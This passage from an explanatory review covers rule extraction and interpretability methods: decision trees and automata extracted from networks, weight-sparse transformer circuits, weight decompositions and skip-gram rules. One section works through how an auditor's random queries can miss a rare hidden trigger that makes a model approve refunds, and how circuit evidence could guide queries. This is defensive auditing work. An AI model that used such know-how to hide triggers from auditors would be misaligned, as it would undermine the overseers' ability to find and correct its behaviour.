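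Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, asks why anyone would train a tree on a network's imperfect answers when the original data are available. These results give a fair answer on accuracy. More simply, an auditor needs the network's answers because a tree learned from the original data describes the data and not the network.

The same figures also show how many of the networks' mistakes the trees reproduce. The promoter and voting tasks have two classes, so whenever a tree and its network disagree, exactly one of them is right. This means the voting trees repeated about 83% of the networks' errors, and the promoter trees only about 40%. Although the promoter trees had a fidelity of 86%, they missed most of the errors an auditor would be looking for.

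### Automata from recurrent networks

TREPAN needs a fixed list of features, whereas a text can have any length and the order of its words can matter. Recurrent networks handle this by updating a vector, their internal state, after each symbol. Researchers usually describe such a network with a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. The DFA accepts a sequence if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. Each entry in the table is a condition-action rule, such as "if the state is 2 and the next symbol is *a*, go to state 3".

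*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts deterministic finite automata with $L^*$, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which uses two types of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a given sequence. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same sequences as the network. If it doesn't, the query returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the two differ.

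$L^*$ is based on a theorem that *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) summarises. Two beginnings of a sequence can share a state if every possible continuation gives the same answer after both, and a finite automaton exists exactly when grouping the beginnings this way produces finitely many groups. The algorithm cannot try every continuation, so it keeps a table with beginnings as rows and a few continuations as columns. Beginnings with identical rows share a state until an added continuation gives different answers after them.

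Suppose the shop also has a small recurrent network that flags a message if it contains "refund" exactly once. R stands for "refund" and O for any other word. At first the only column is for the empty continuation, so the table records whether the network flags each beginning. The network flags R and RO, but not the empty message, O or RR. $L^*$ therefore proposes two states, "not flagged" and "flagged", with each R switching between them and each O leaving the state unchanged.

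This automaton flags every message with an odd number of refunds. It is right about messages with none, one or two, and wrong about messages with three. An equivalence query returns RRR, which the automaton accepts and the network rejects. The mistake was to treat RR like the empty message, and adding one more R separates them, so R becomes a second column:

| Beginning | Flagged if nothing follows | Flagged if R follows | State |
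|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | yes | no refund yet |
| O | no | yes | no refund yet |
| R | yes | no | one refund |
| RO | yes | no | one refund |
| RR | no | no | two or more (new) |
| RRO | no | no | two or more (new) |
| RRR | no | no | two or more (new) |

RR no longer matches the empty message, so the automaton needs a third state. Nothing leads out of that state, and the new automaton agrees with the network on every message. Membership queries would have exposed the error only if one had happened to contain three refunds. More generally, a finite number of labelled examples usually cannot identify the whole set of accepted sequences, as *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes.

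### Finding the counterexamples

Nobody can run a network on infinitely many sequences, so an extraction method has to approximate the equivalence query. Random sampling is the simplest substitute, but it is slow to find disagreements when the automaton and the network agree on nearly everything. Weiss and colleagues search the network's internal states instead, which makes their method eclectic rather than purely pedagogical.

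They divide the space of state vectors into regions, starting with just one, and treat each region as a state of a second, rougher automaton. The search follows sequences through both automata at once and looks for two that end in the same region but in different states of the automaton from $L^*$. Some continuation must separate those two states, so the search adds it to both sequences and runs the network on the results. If the network's output differs from the $L^*$ automaton's on either extended sequence, that sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise, the region contains vectors that behave differently, and the search splits it.

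Every counterexample is genuine because the network has classified it. Each state in the final automaton is therefore justified by a concrete input. But the two automata can agree with each other while both differ from the network, and Weiss and colleagues offer no guarantee against this.

Their first test used the Tomita grammars, seven small languages of 0s and 1s that are standard in this field. One contains every string with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. They trained a GRU, a common type of recurrent network, on each grammar and extracted the correct automaton all seven times, in under two seconds each. They then trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages that needed five or ten states. With a 30-second limit, 36 of the extractions finished and recovered exactly the language the network was trained on.

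The more telling test for an auditor used a language of balanced parentheses with letters mixed in. No finite automaton can handle every depth of nesting, so each counterexample could only extend the automaton by one level. In 400 seconds, the state-based search found ten counterexamples for a GRU and reached a depth of eight, and the automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of the network's training sequences. Random sampling found two counterexamples and reached a depth of two, with 87% agreement. One of the ten counterexamples from the state-based search was an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, even though it had correctly classified all of its roughly 44,700 training sequences.

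Weiss and colleagues also trained a network to recognise simple email addresses. It made no errors on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples, yet within seconds the search found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem". In 400 seconds, random sampling found only an example that the researchers had supplied. The extraction produced an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training data, and then ran out of time. So queries can expose faults in a network even when its behaviour is too complicated to summarise with them.

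### Where automata extraction is unstable

Many researchers have skipped equivalence queries and built automata directly from recorded state vectors. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) sorted the vectors into *K* clusters, treated each cluster as a state, and drew the observed transitions between clusters. They used second-order networks, which multiply each input by each unit of the state, and made 130 extractions for each Tomita grammar, varying the starting values and *K*. On average, 75% of the extractions gave the correct automaton, with a range of 50% to 100% across grammars.

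Most of the variation came from *K*. If *K* is too small, two real states end up in one cluster, and the same symbol appears to lead from that cluster to two different clusters. Wang and colleagues keep the more frequent transition and discard the other. This makes the automaton deterministic but deletes the kind of exception that a rare input would trigger.

In a second study, *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied the same procedure to five types of network, all with perfect training accuracy. On the two hardest grammars, the procedure extracted the correct automaton only from second-order networks and a closely related type, and never from GRUs or LSTMs, which were in wide use at the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the states of GRUs and LSTMs do not lie in separate regions of space, so clustering by distance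 cannot find them. Weiss and colleagues extracted correct automata from GRUs on the same grammars. Their networks were set up differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the clustering failed even though the GRUs had learned the languages.

Jacobsson (2006) found similar problems throughout the field in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, a thesis that includes his 2005 review. Searching a grid of regions becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state units. Recording only the states that occur on real data takes less computation, but it can leave the automaton with contradictory transitions, or with none for some symbols. Jacobsson also found no study that had tested fidelity separately from accuracy. Separate tests matter because some incorrect automata in Wang and colleagues' 2017 study classified long strings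 better than the networks they came from.

The most fundamental objection in the review comes from John Kolen, who called automata extraction "fool's gold" in 1993. A network's state varies continuously, and Kolen showed that different ways of dividing a continuous system into discrete states can yield different classes of machine. Jacobsson accepts the point but thinks it doesn't rule out extraction. Mike Casey proved that if a network robustly implements a finite automaton, extraction can in principle recover it. If finer and finer divisions keep producing more states, that is a sign that no finite automaton fits the network.

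Jacobsson knew of only one method that ignored the network's internal states. It ran the network on every string up to a chosen length, and its developers reported that it recovered correct automata more often than clustering did. But the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. The 28-symbol alphabet of the parentheses test has about 300 trillion strings of length ten, and a language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens.

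Researchers have since tried automata extraction on transformers. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) extends the approach of Weiss and colleagues by training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) argues that the resulting automaton follows the states of the recurrent network, so it queries the transformer directly.

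### Triggers that sampling misses

A successful query settles the matter, since the model either approves a refund for a given message or it doesn't. A long run of unsuccessful ones settles much less. If a trigger occurs in a share *p* of the sampled inputs, the chance that *n* independent samples all miss it is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

For a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. Suppose the shop's model approves any refund request that contains three specific words, each found in 1% of messages. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so only one invented message in a million would contain all three words, and a 95% chance of seeing one would take about three million queries. If customers who use one of the words usually use the others too, real messages would contain the trigger far more often than TREPAN's invented ones.

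A single query containing the trigger would not be enough either, because TREPAN's stopping rule accepts a leaf where a few per cent of the inputs get a different answer, and its priority formula puts a node last if almost no inputs reach it. Both choices suit a short summary of typical behaviour, but they make exceptions harder to find. A rule can have high fidelity on ordinary messages and still miss the exception, as the rule that never predicts "Sorry" did.

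The rules are also limited to the features the analyst listed. If the analyst left out a feature for one of the three words, no number of queries can add it to the rules.

Rules extracted by querying can miss rare triggers even when they come with a statistical guarantee. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) calculates how many samples an analyst needs to be confident that a tree disagrees with a model on no more than a chosen share of inputs. The paper applies this to gender bias in language models based on BERT, an early Google transformer, and its most frequent extracted rule links "nurse" to "female". The guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. If it allows disagreement on 1% of them, the tree can miss a trigger that occurs once in 1,000 inputs and still meet the guarantee. The paper also notes that generating extra inputs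 at each leaf, as TREPAN does, changes the distribution and would require a new analysis.

Queries also do not show how a model arrives at its answers. Two models that answer every query the same way will yield the same rules, even if one contains a circuit for an input that nobody tried.

### Using circuit evidence to choose queries

The email and parentheses tests are the best evidence here that examining a network's internal states helps. The state-based search and the random search had the same time limit and the same network, but only the state-based search found the faults, by using the internal states to decide which sequences to run. Iqbal describes an older method, DEDEC, that also examines the network's internals to guide its queries. It analyses the weights to find which inputs an output depends on, then learns rules by querying the network about those inputs.

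An analyst with a circuit could do the same for the shop's model. Suppose a feature strongly promotes approval but almost never activates on ordinary messages. Its incoming weights may indicate which words would activate it, and the analyst can write a few dozen messages containing those words. If the words are right, the analyst could find in minutes a rule that three million random messages might miss. Friedman and colleagues' absence rules could guide queries about exceptions in the same way.

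For rules that are uncertain or rarely used but may be important, Jacobsson suggests putting the network directly into the relevant state and then feeding in each possible next symbol, rather than searching for an input that produces that state. This shows what the network would do from that state, but not whether any real input leads to it, so an auditor would still want to find such an input.

The queries also check the circuit. A feature's weights may promote approval while other parts of the model cancel the effect, and running the model on the constructed messages would show this. A trigger missing from the circuit is harder to catch. Weiss and colleagues could search the whole state of a small recurrent network, but a transformer has a vector at every position and layer, and an analyst examines only the features in a dictionary. A trigger that is rare in the text used to build the dictionary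 may have no feature of its own, in which case the analyst would have no reason to write the message that sets it off.

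## Finding units that a rule can name

A dictionary of features is only one way to divide a transformer into parts, and the choice of parts limits which rules an analyst can write. A language model's units don't come with names, unlike those of a network built from named rules, so the analyst has to look for units that can be named meaningfully.

In the shop's rule, the condition "if the refund feature is active" helps an auditor only if the feature is active on messages about refunds and on few others. The unit also needs to have few connections, because an action that runs through thousands of later units is too long to write down. Finally, the unit should belong to the model itself, because a rule about a unit in an analyst's approximation may be true only of the approximation.

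### Neurons, features and pieces of weights

Neurons and attention heads are the obvious candidates, since the model computes with them directly. Superposition rules out many neurons, because a neuron that helps represent several features has no single condition. The problem with attention heads is that several may share one function. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a four-layer model with 67 million parameters in which one head, which an analyst would normally call the previous-token head, gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Other heads in the same layer do the same thing more weakly, and the behaviour depends on two small pieces of the query and key weights that extend across the heads. Without the interaction between these two pieces, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had shown much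 of it.

Features from sparse autoencoders are easier to name, as are those from transcoders, small networks that learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input with only a few features active at a time. But the analyst chooses how many features the network can learn, and a larger number tends to split broad features into narrow ones. "Refund" might become "refund in a complaint" and "refund in a question", which turns one rule into several. Braun and colleagues observed this splitting in transcoders trained on their model. Circuits built from such features can also be very large. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work whose circuits had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

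Learned features may also misrepresent how the model reaches its output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose logic is known, where the transcoders replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps. Rules extracted from these transcoders would predict the output correctly but get the intermediate conditions wrong.

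Another option is to break up the weights themselves. An analyst can write any weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad W x = \sum_c u_c\,(v_c^\top x)$$

Piece *c* measures how much of the pattern $v_c$ is present in the incoming vector *x* and adds that amount of $u_c$ to the output. Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, call these pieces "Detector-Effector Units". They obtain these units by singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix exactly without training.

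A matrix has many such decompositions, and most of them are meaningless. Braun and colleagues train the pieces to be meaningful by requiring that the model need as few of them as possible on any one input, and that it still work when the others are switched off, partly or completely, in any combination. During training, an adversary searches for the combination that does the most damage. Of 38,912 available pieces, about 10,000 ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position. Allowing more pieces did not increase the number in use, so there was no sign of splitting. A language model judge rated the pieces about as coherent as transcoder features.

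This decomposition is still an approximation. When the model runs on only the pieces that matter for each input, it predicts text about as well as it did after a tenth of its training. The circuits are also large. The one that predicts the `>` that closes `< u , v` has 158 pieces. Naming that many would be a lot of work, although *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) may make it easier by linking each piece of GPT-2 small's weights to the activation features it reads and writes.

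### Training with nearly all weights at zero

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, changed the model instead of looking for better units in an ordinary one. Nearly every weight in their weight-sparse transformers is zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream (the entries in its vector at each position). This limit discourages spreading a concept over many neurons or channels, which takes many connections.

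After each training update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A milder limit on activations leaves about a quarter of them nonzero at each location. A table of which token tends to follow which stays dense, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. Most of the models had eight layers and handled up to 256 tokens of Python code generated by OpenAI's own models.

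To compare circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In others, it decides whether a loop needs `in` or a colon, whether a program should open a file for reading or writing, or whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They then searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do each task. Each unit, or node, is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search learns an on-off switch for every node, balancing the loss on the task against the number of nodes that stay on. It fixes each switched-off node at its average activity over the training text. The target is a loss of 0.15, or a probability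 of about 86% on the right token.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predict ordinary code equally well. Ablating only the nodes in a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the circuit's task. Even single weights are easier to describe in sparse models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found short descriptions that held up on new text for about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

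A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics processors work fastest on solid blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant made it more capable and easier to interpret, but keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains unsolved.

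### The quote-closing circuit

The clearest of the circuits closes strings. Python code that begins `print('hello` has to continue with `')`, and code that begins `print("hello` has to continue with `")`. The model represents each opening pair, `('` or `("`, as one token. Gao and colleagues found a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges that does the task almost perfectly:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to both opening tokens and writes a positive signal to a channel that the researchers call the "quote detector".
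2. A second neuron writes to another channel, the "quote type classifier", which is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the quote detector as its key, so it attends to the opening token.
4. The head copies the type signal from there to the current position, where a positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

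The quote detector and the head's query and key channel together locate the opening token, and they form the detector. The executor is the head's value channel with the weights after it, which turn the copied signal into a higher probability for one closing token. The type signal connects the two. It depends on the input and so belongs to the condition, but its sign also selects the action. The circuit therefore gives a pair of rules:

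```
IF      the string opened with ("
THEN    raise the probability of ")

IF      the string opened with ('
THEN    raise the probability of ')

TESTED  on Python prompts that differ only in the opening quote
```

Good evidence supports the names in these rules. The head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, both on the task and across the training text. Gao and colleagues chose this node as a good example, and they say that other nodes are less consistent. They also checked that the head's query is constant, as the rules assume. Fixing the query at one value raised the loss on ordinary code by only about a sixth as much as setting it to zero did.

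The rules also show that the circuit, as the researchers describe it, has no part that recognises the end of a string. If a line contains a finished double-quoted string and then an open single-quoted one, the head would find two opening tokens with opposite signs, and the description gives no reason for it to favour the later one. The full model probably does distinguish them, because the head's output is near zero outside strings. An auditor should therefore limit the rules to text with one opening quote, or look for the missing condition in the rest of the model. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in all, and 32 of them are still unexplained.

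### When the size of an activation matters

The quote circuit depends only on the sign of its type signal. The bracket-depth circuit, which closes a Python list with `]` if the list is flat and `]]` if it is nested, also depends on how large an activation is.

The token `[` writes to three channels that act as bracket detectors. A head in layer 2 combines them into one value, which is high at every open bracket. Its queries are almost zero and its keys are the same everywhere, so it attends equally to all the tokens so far and outputs an average:

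$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i \approx \frac{b\,v}{n}$$

Here $o_i$ is the combined value at token *i*, *b* is the number of open brackets, *v* is the value at each bracket, and *n* is the number of tokens. The head writes *d* to a channel that Gao and colleagues interpret as nesting depth.

A second head, in layer 4, uses depth to determine whether to raise the probability of `]]`. Its attention sink absorbs the head's attention unless some token matches strongly enough. When *d* is small, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head has almost no effect. When *d* is large, the head attends to the text and raises that probability.

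The weak point is the division by *n*. Suppose that *v* is 1 and the second head responds when *d* exceeds 0.15:

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]`, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]`, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]`, wrong |
| Short flat list after a stray `[` | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]`, wrong |

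The long nested list gives the same average as the short flat one, so the second head can't tell them apart. With these invented numbers, an accurate rule would be:

```
IF      open brackets so far ÷ tokens so far > 0.15
THEN    raise the probability of "]]"
```

The condition "if the list is nested" would be easier to read, but it would hide both errors. The accurate version is closer to the weighted sums that remain in some MofN rules.

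Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict both failures, and both occurred in the full, unpruned model. A code comment with unmatched open brackets caused the model to close a flat list with `]]`. Very long nested lists caused it to write `]`, and the errors closely tracked the size of the depth signal. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is the best evidence that an auditor can learn something about an ordinary model from a sparse model's rule. It doesn't prove that the dense models contain the same circuit, since any mechanism that averages over the text could have the same weakness.

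To find out how often the size of a node's value matters, the researchers forced every node in their circuits to take one of two values. The circuits still worked on many tasks, though the results were noisy. Models with more total parameters handled the restriction better than smaller ones, but having fewer nonzero weights made it harder to handle. Sparsity therefore seems to make circuits smaller but their signals harder to reduce to on and off. Some of the nodes that couldn't be reduced to two values were still understandable. One in the bracket circuit has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. A rule can include all three levels if its author records the two thresholds between them.

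### A rule with a variable

The third circuit that Gao and colleagues analysed by hand tracks a variable's type. The prompt sets a variable called `current` to either `set()` or an empty string, `""`, and the model must later follow the name with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. A head in layer 4 first copies the name `current` onto the value's token. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to the position marked with that name and copies the value forward.

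The mechanism resembles the induction circuit, in which one head leaves a label that a later head detects. The natural rule for it uses X to stand for any variable name: "if X was set to `set()` and the current token is X, raise the probability of `.add`". However, the variable in this task is always called `current`, so the test supports the rule only for that name. The researchers wrote a second task with varying names, but they did not analyse it by hand.

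The researchers spent roughly a day on each of the three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. They are "confident" about the quote circuit, "reasonably confident" about the bracket circuit, and only "believe" that the model tracks types in the way described. The channels in the type circuit have 100 edges to the rest of the model, and those in the bracket circuit have 283. The attention channels and neurons that the researchers left out of their description of the bracket circuit have another 1,217. They think an analyst could have found the quote circuit without a task to guide the search, but probably not the other two. This matters to auditors, who often don't know in advance which behaviour to look for.

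### Units that change their meaning

A small circuit is useful only if its nodes do the same thing in the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple English stories and reproduced the main result for two of three tasks, with a weaker version for the third. But some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence was unrelated to whether the sentence was a question. Another node was positive on male names before pruning and negative on female names afterward. Naming either node after its behaviour in the pruned circuit would make a rule wrong about the full model.

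Pruning even found a circuit for a nonsensical task. Drori looked for a circuit that predicted "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, in sentences where "he" or "she" belonged. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. With so many nodes to choose from, the search can find a combination that produces almost any simple output, whether or not the model computes it that way.

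Some of these failures do not apply to the quote-closing circuit. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, and suspects that average values would have been more faithful, though with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues used averages and checked their three circuits by hand. Drori also blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The failures are therefore a reason to compare each node's activity in the circuit with its activity in the full model before naming the node.

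Braun and colleagues met the same problem in a dense model. Given "The princess lost", their model predicted "her" with a probability of 0.586. A circuit of six pieces raised this to 0.895, and the pieces were easy to interpret. One path carried femaleness from "princess", and another signalled that "lost" should be followed by a pronoun. But when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit that withstood this test much better, though not perfectly, needed 150 pieces.

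The 158-piece angle-bracket circuit had to meet this stricter standard, which Gao and colleagues did not apply to their 12 nodes. The two models also differ in training data and units. The difference in circuit size is therefore weak evidence of how much simpler the sparse model's mechanism is.

### Carrying the units over to dense models

Nobody is likely to deploy a sparse model that costs 100 times as much to run as a dense one, so auditors will mostly face dense models. Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connecting the two with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has one map from the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and another map back. It works like a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations.

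Training also uses mixed runs, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and it penalises any difference between their output and the dense model's. These runs are needed because, even with accurate translation, the two models might compute different things with the same information. Each run switches models only once, because training on every possible mixture of layers would take too much computation.

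The researchers tried bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the first test, they gave it a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to match a single-quoted one, and used the bridge to carry that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. The second test used a channel that marks lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should end in a colon. Changing it on the line `return True` made a colon more likely, but the effect was smaller.

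These results come from two hand-picked channels in one small model, and the researchers call them preliminary. They suggest that "quote type" corresponds to something real in the dense model, which would let an auditor use the term in a rule's condition. They don't show that the dense model reads that signal through the same few connections, so the rest of the rule still needs evidence. Because sparse training seems to take too much computing power to explain an entire frontier model, Gao and colleagues suggest bridging only a narrow set of inputs, such as cases of deception or refusal.

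Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a separate sparse model. In August 2026 they proposed replacing each weight matrix *W* of a finished dense model with a product of two sparse ones:

$$h W \approx h A B = \sum_i (h A_{:,i})\, B_{i,:}$$

Unit *i* reads the few entries of the incoming vector *h* where column *i* of *A* is nonzero, and writes to the few outputs where row *i* of *B* is nonzero. Like the pieces from singular value decomposition, each unit is a detector joined to an executor, but it has far fewer connections. The method chooses *A* and *B* to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a sample of real activations, using at most a fixed number of nonzero entries.

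In a test on one matrix of GPT-2 small, the sparse factors came close to the original model's performance after a few thousand tokens, while transcoders and a version of Braun and colleagues' method needed about a million. The sparse factors also gave smaller circuits on four standard tasks, where it took fewer edges to preserve the behaviour and fewer removals to damage it. To see whether sparsity was responsible, Yan and colleagues ran the same tests on singular value decomposition and a random decomposition, both of which reproduce the matrix exactly. Both needed more edges, so the advantage comes from limiting the connections and not merely from splitting the matrix.

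Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once was harder, because the small errors added up. Yan and colleagues then retrained the nonzero values without adding connections, and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start:

| Model | Training text used | Nonzero weights | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.19 million tokens | 26.77 million | 3.90 |
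| Sparse factors, retrained | 20.6 million tokens | 26.77 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 2,884 million tokens | 26.77 million | 3.45 |

The retrained model needed less than 1% of the text to match the one trained from scratch. Circuits in the two models were about equally good on two of the four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit hurt performance in the retrained model but hardly did in the one trained from scratch.

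The saving is large, but retraining rewards the new model for predicting text well, not for agreeing with the original, so the two can have a similar loss and still differ on a particular input. An auditor would have to retest any rule on the original model. The method has also had little testing at scale. Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model in the study.

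Sparse connections don't guarantee that a unit has a meaning, either. When Yan and colleagues examined six important units in a circuit for comparing numbers, four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. They also warn that the units are not unique. Different sample text, a different starting point or a different budget can divide the same matrix differently, so the question of consistency from the 1995 survey also applies here. If a rule mentions unit 205, an auditor can check it only with the same two factors, so the factors have to be kept with the rule.

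## How to write down when a detector fires

Keeping the factors with the rule establishes what "unit 205" refers to, but an analyst still has to write down when the unit is active, and a label such as "Canadian places" is not precise enough.

Two recent methods produce conditions that a program can check. Friedman and colleagues derive the conditions from the weights of attention heads. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim have a language model write a short Python function that predicts when a single weight matters.

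### Two scores from one equation

Friedman and colleagues asked when an attention head's output contains a particular output feature. To find these output features, they trained a separate autoencoder on each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. They took the input features from an existing autoencoder for the residual stream.

Replacing each input vector in the head's equation with its sum of features, and leaving out the error term, gives

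$$y_t^\top u \;\approx\; \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, \underbrace{d_k^\top W_V^\top u}_{\text{value score}}$$

where *u* is the vector that the autoencoder uses to detect the output feature. The output feature is active when this total is positive. The same replacement inside the attention weights gives

$$a_{t,i} \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_q \sum_k f_q(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, \underbrace{d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k}_{\text{attention score}}\Big)$$

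Value scores add up, but the head exponentiates attention scores and divides each result by the total over all positions, so a strong match at one token takes attention away from all the others. This competition produces exceptions and counts, but a rule about one pair of features ignores it.

In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers use a similar method, QK attributions, to explain why a head attended where it did in one prompt. Friedman and colleagues want rules that hold for any prompt, so they have to predict where the head will attend.

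### Skip-gram rules

A skip-gram rule has the general form "[k] … [q] → u", where *k* is the key feature, *q* is the query feature at the current token, and *u* is the output feature.

In the first layer, the rules can refer to actual words because each input vector stands for a single token. For example, one output feature in GPT-2 small follows the pattern "If … then". Its best key feature responds to "If", with a value score of 0.139, and that key's best query feature responds to "then", with an attention score of 0.132. In later layers, the key and query features *k* and *q* are computed by earlier layers, so they also need rules to describe them, and the patterns become longer, such as "[a] … [b] … [c] → d". MLP layers also process the features between attention layers, and a chain of attention rules omits that processing.

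The input dictionary has 24,576 features, so every output feature has about 604 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues first take the 100 key features with the highest value scores, and for each of them the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They then rank the resulting 10,000 pairs in one of two ways:

- The weight-based ranking multiplies a pair's two scores.
- The gradient-based ranking attaches a multiplier of 1 to each pair's attention score. It then measures, on a small set of training passages, how much the output feature would change if that multiplier moved slightly.

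The description of the output feature joins the top-ranked entries with "or". It cannot express exceptions, because the shortlist favours the highest value scores and so leaves out the features that suppress the output. Also, adding another entry to an "or" list can only make the description apply to more text.

The search also relies on the same feature attracting attention and supplying the content. Friedman and colleagues give a counterexample, an output feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective. The head attends to that token because of its position, but what it copies depends on the word's meaning. The previous-token head in the induction circuit also attends by position, so a search for a single key feature could easily miss its rule.

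### How well the lists predict

Friedman and colleagues tested the lists on 100 features per head, asking only whether each feature was active or not. Precision is the share of a list's "active" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of active cases that the list catches. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

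Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. The gradient-based ranking achieved higher recall with fewer rules, but its precision was lower. F1 was generally lower in the higher layers, whose features also needed more rules. They think the input features may be part of the cause, since a rule has no good terms to use if the autoencoder divides the vectors badly.

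The test used equal numbers of active and inactive cases, which makes the scores higher than they would be on ordinary text. A list that always predicts "active" would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.7 is only slightly better than always predicting "active".

Precision also depends heavily on how rare the feature is. Suppose a list fires on 90% of active cases and 10% of inactive ones. In a balanced test, its precision is 90%. If the feature is active at only 10 of 1,000 tokens, the list fires correctly on 9 tokens and wrongly on 99, so its precision falls to about 8%. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours recall, because randomly chosen inactive passages seldom resemble the active ones. An auditor using such a list on real messages would have to measure its precision again.

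### Absence rules

An absence rule, written "[k′] … [q] ↛ u", is about a distractor, which is Friedman and colleagues' term for a key feature with a negative value score.

Suppose a head in the shop's model writes an apology feature at the start of each reply. The customer's message contains "refund" and eight neutral tokens. To keep the sums short, let each token have a single attention score and a single value that already include the strength of its features. The neutral tokens have a score of 0 and a value of 0, and "refund" has a score of 2 and a value of +1. The exponential gives each neutral token a weight of 1 and "refund" a weight of $e^2 \approx 7.39$, so the head's output is

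$$\frac{7.39 \times 1}{7.39 + 8} \approx +0.48$$

Now add "thank", with a score of 4 and a value of −1. Its weight is $e^4 \approx 54.60$:

$$\frac{7.39 \times 1 - 54.60 \times 1}{7.39 + 54.60 + 8} \approx -0.67$$

The total is negative, so the apology feature is off, even though "refund" is still there and the skip-gram rule still predicts an apology.

Most of the drop would occur even without the negative value. "Thank" takes 78% of the attention, so if its value were 0, the output would still fall from 0.48 to 0.11. One of Friedman and colleagues' examples seems to work this way. A first-layer feature follows the pattern ":// … com" and is active at the end of web addresses, except in their example of an address that contains "twitter". The value score for "twitter" is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", but "com" attends more strongly to "twitter" (0.097) than to "://" (0.079).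 An analyst who looked only for large negative value scores would miss this exception.

To estimate how common distractors are, Friedman and colleagues took one strong pair for each output feature and looked for another key feature with a higher attention score and a negative value score. They report the result inconsistently. For the first layer, the abstract reports distractors for over a fourth of features and the introduction for over a third. The results section reports them for a majority of features.

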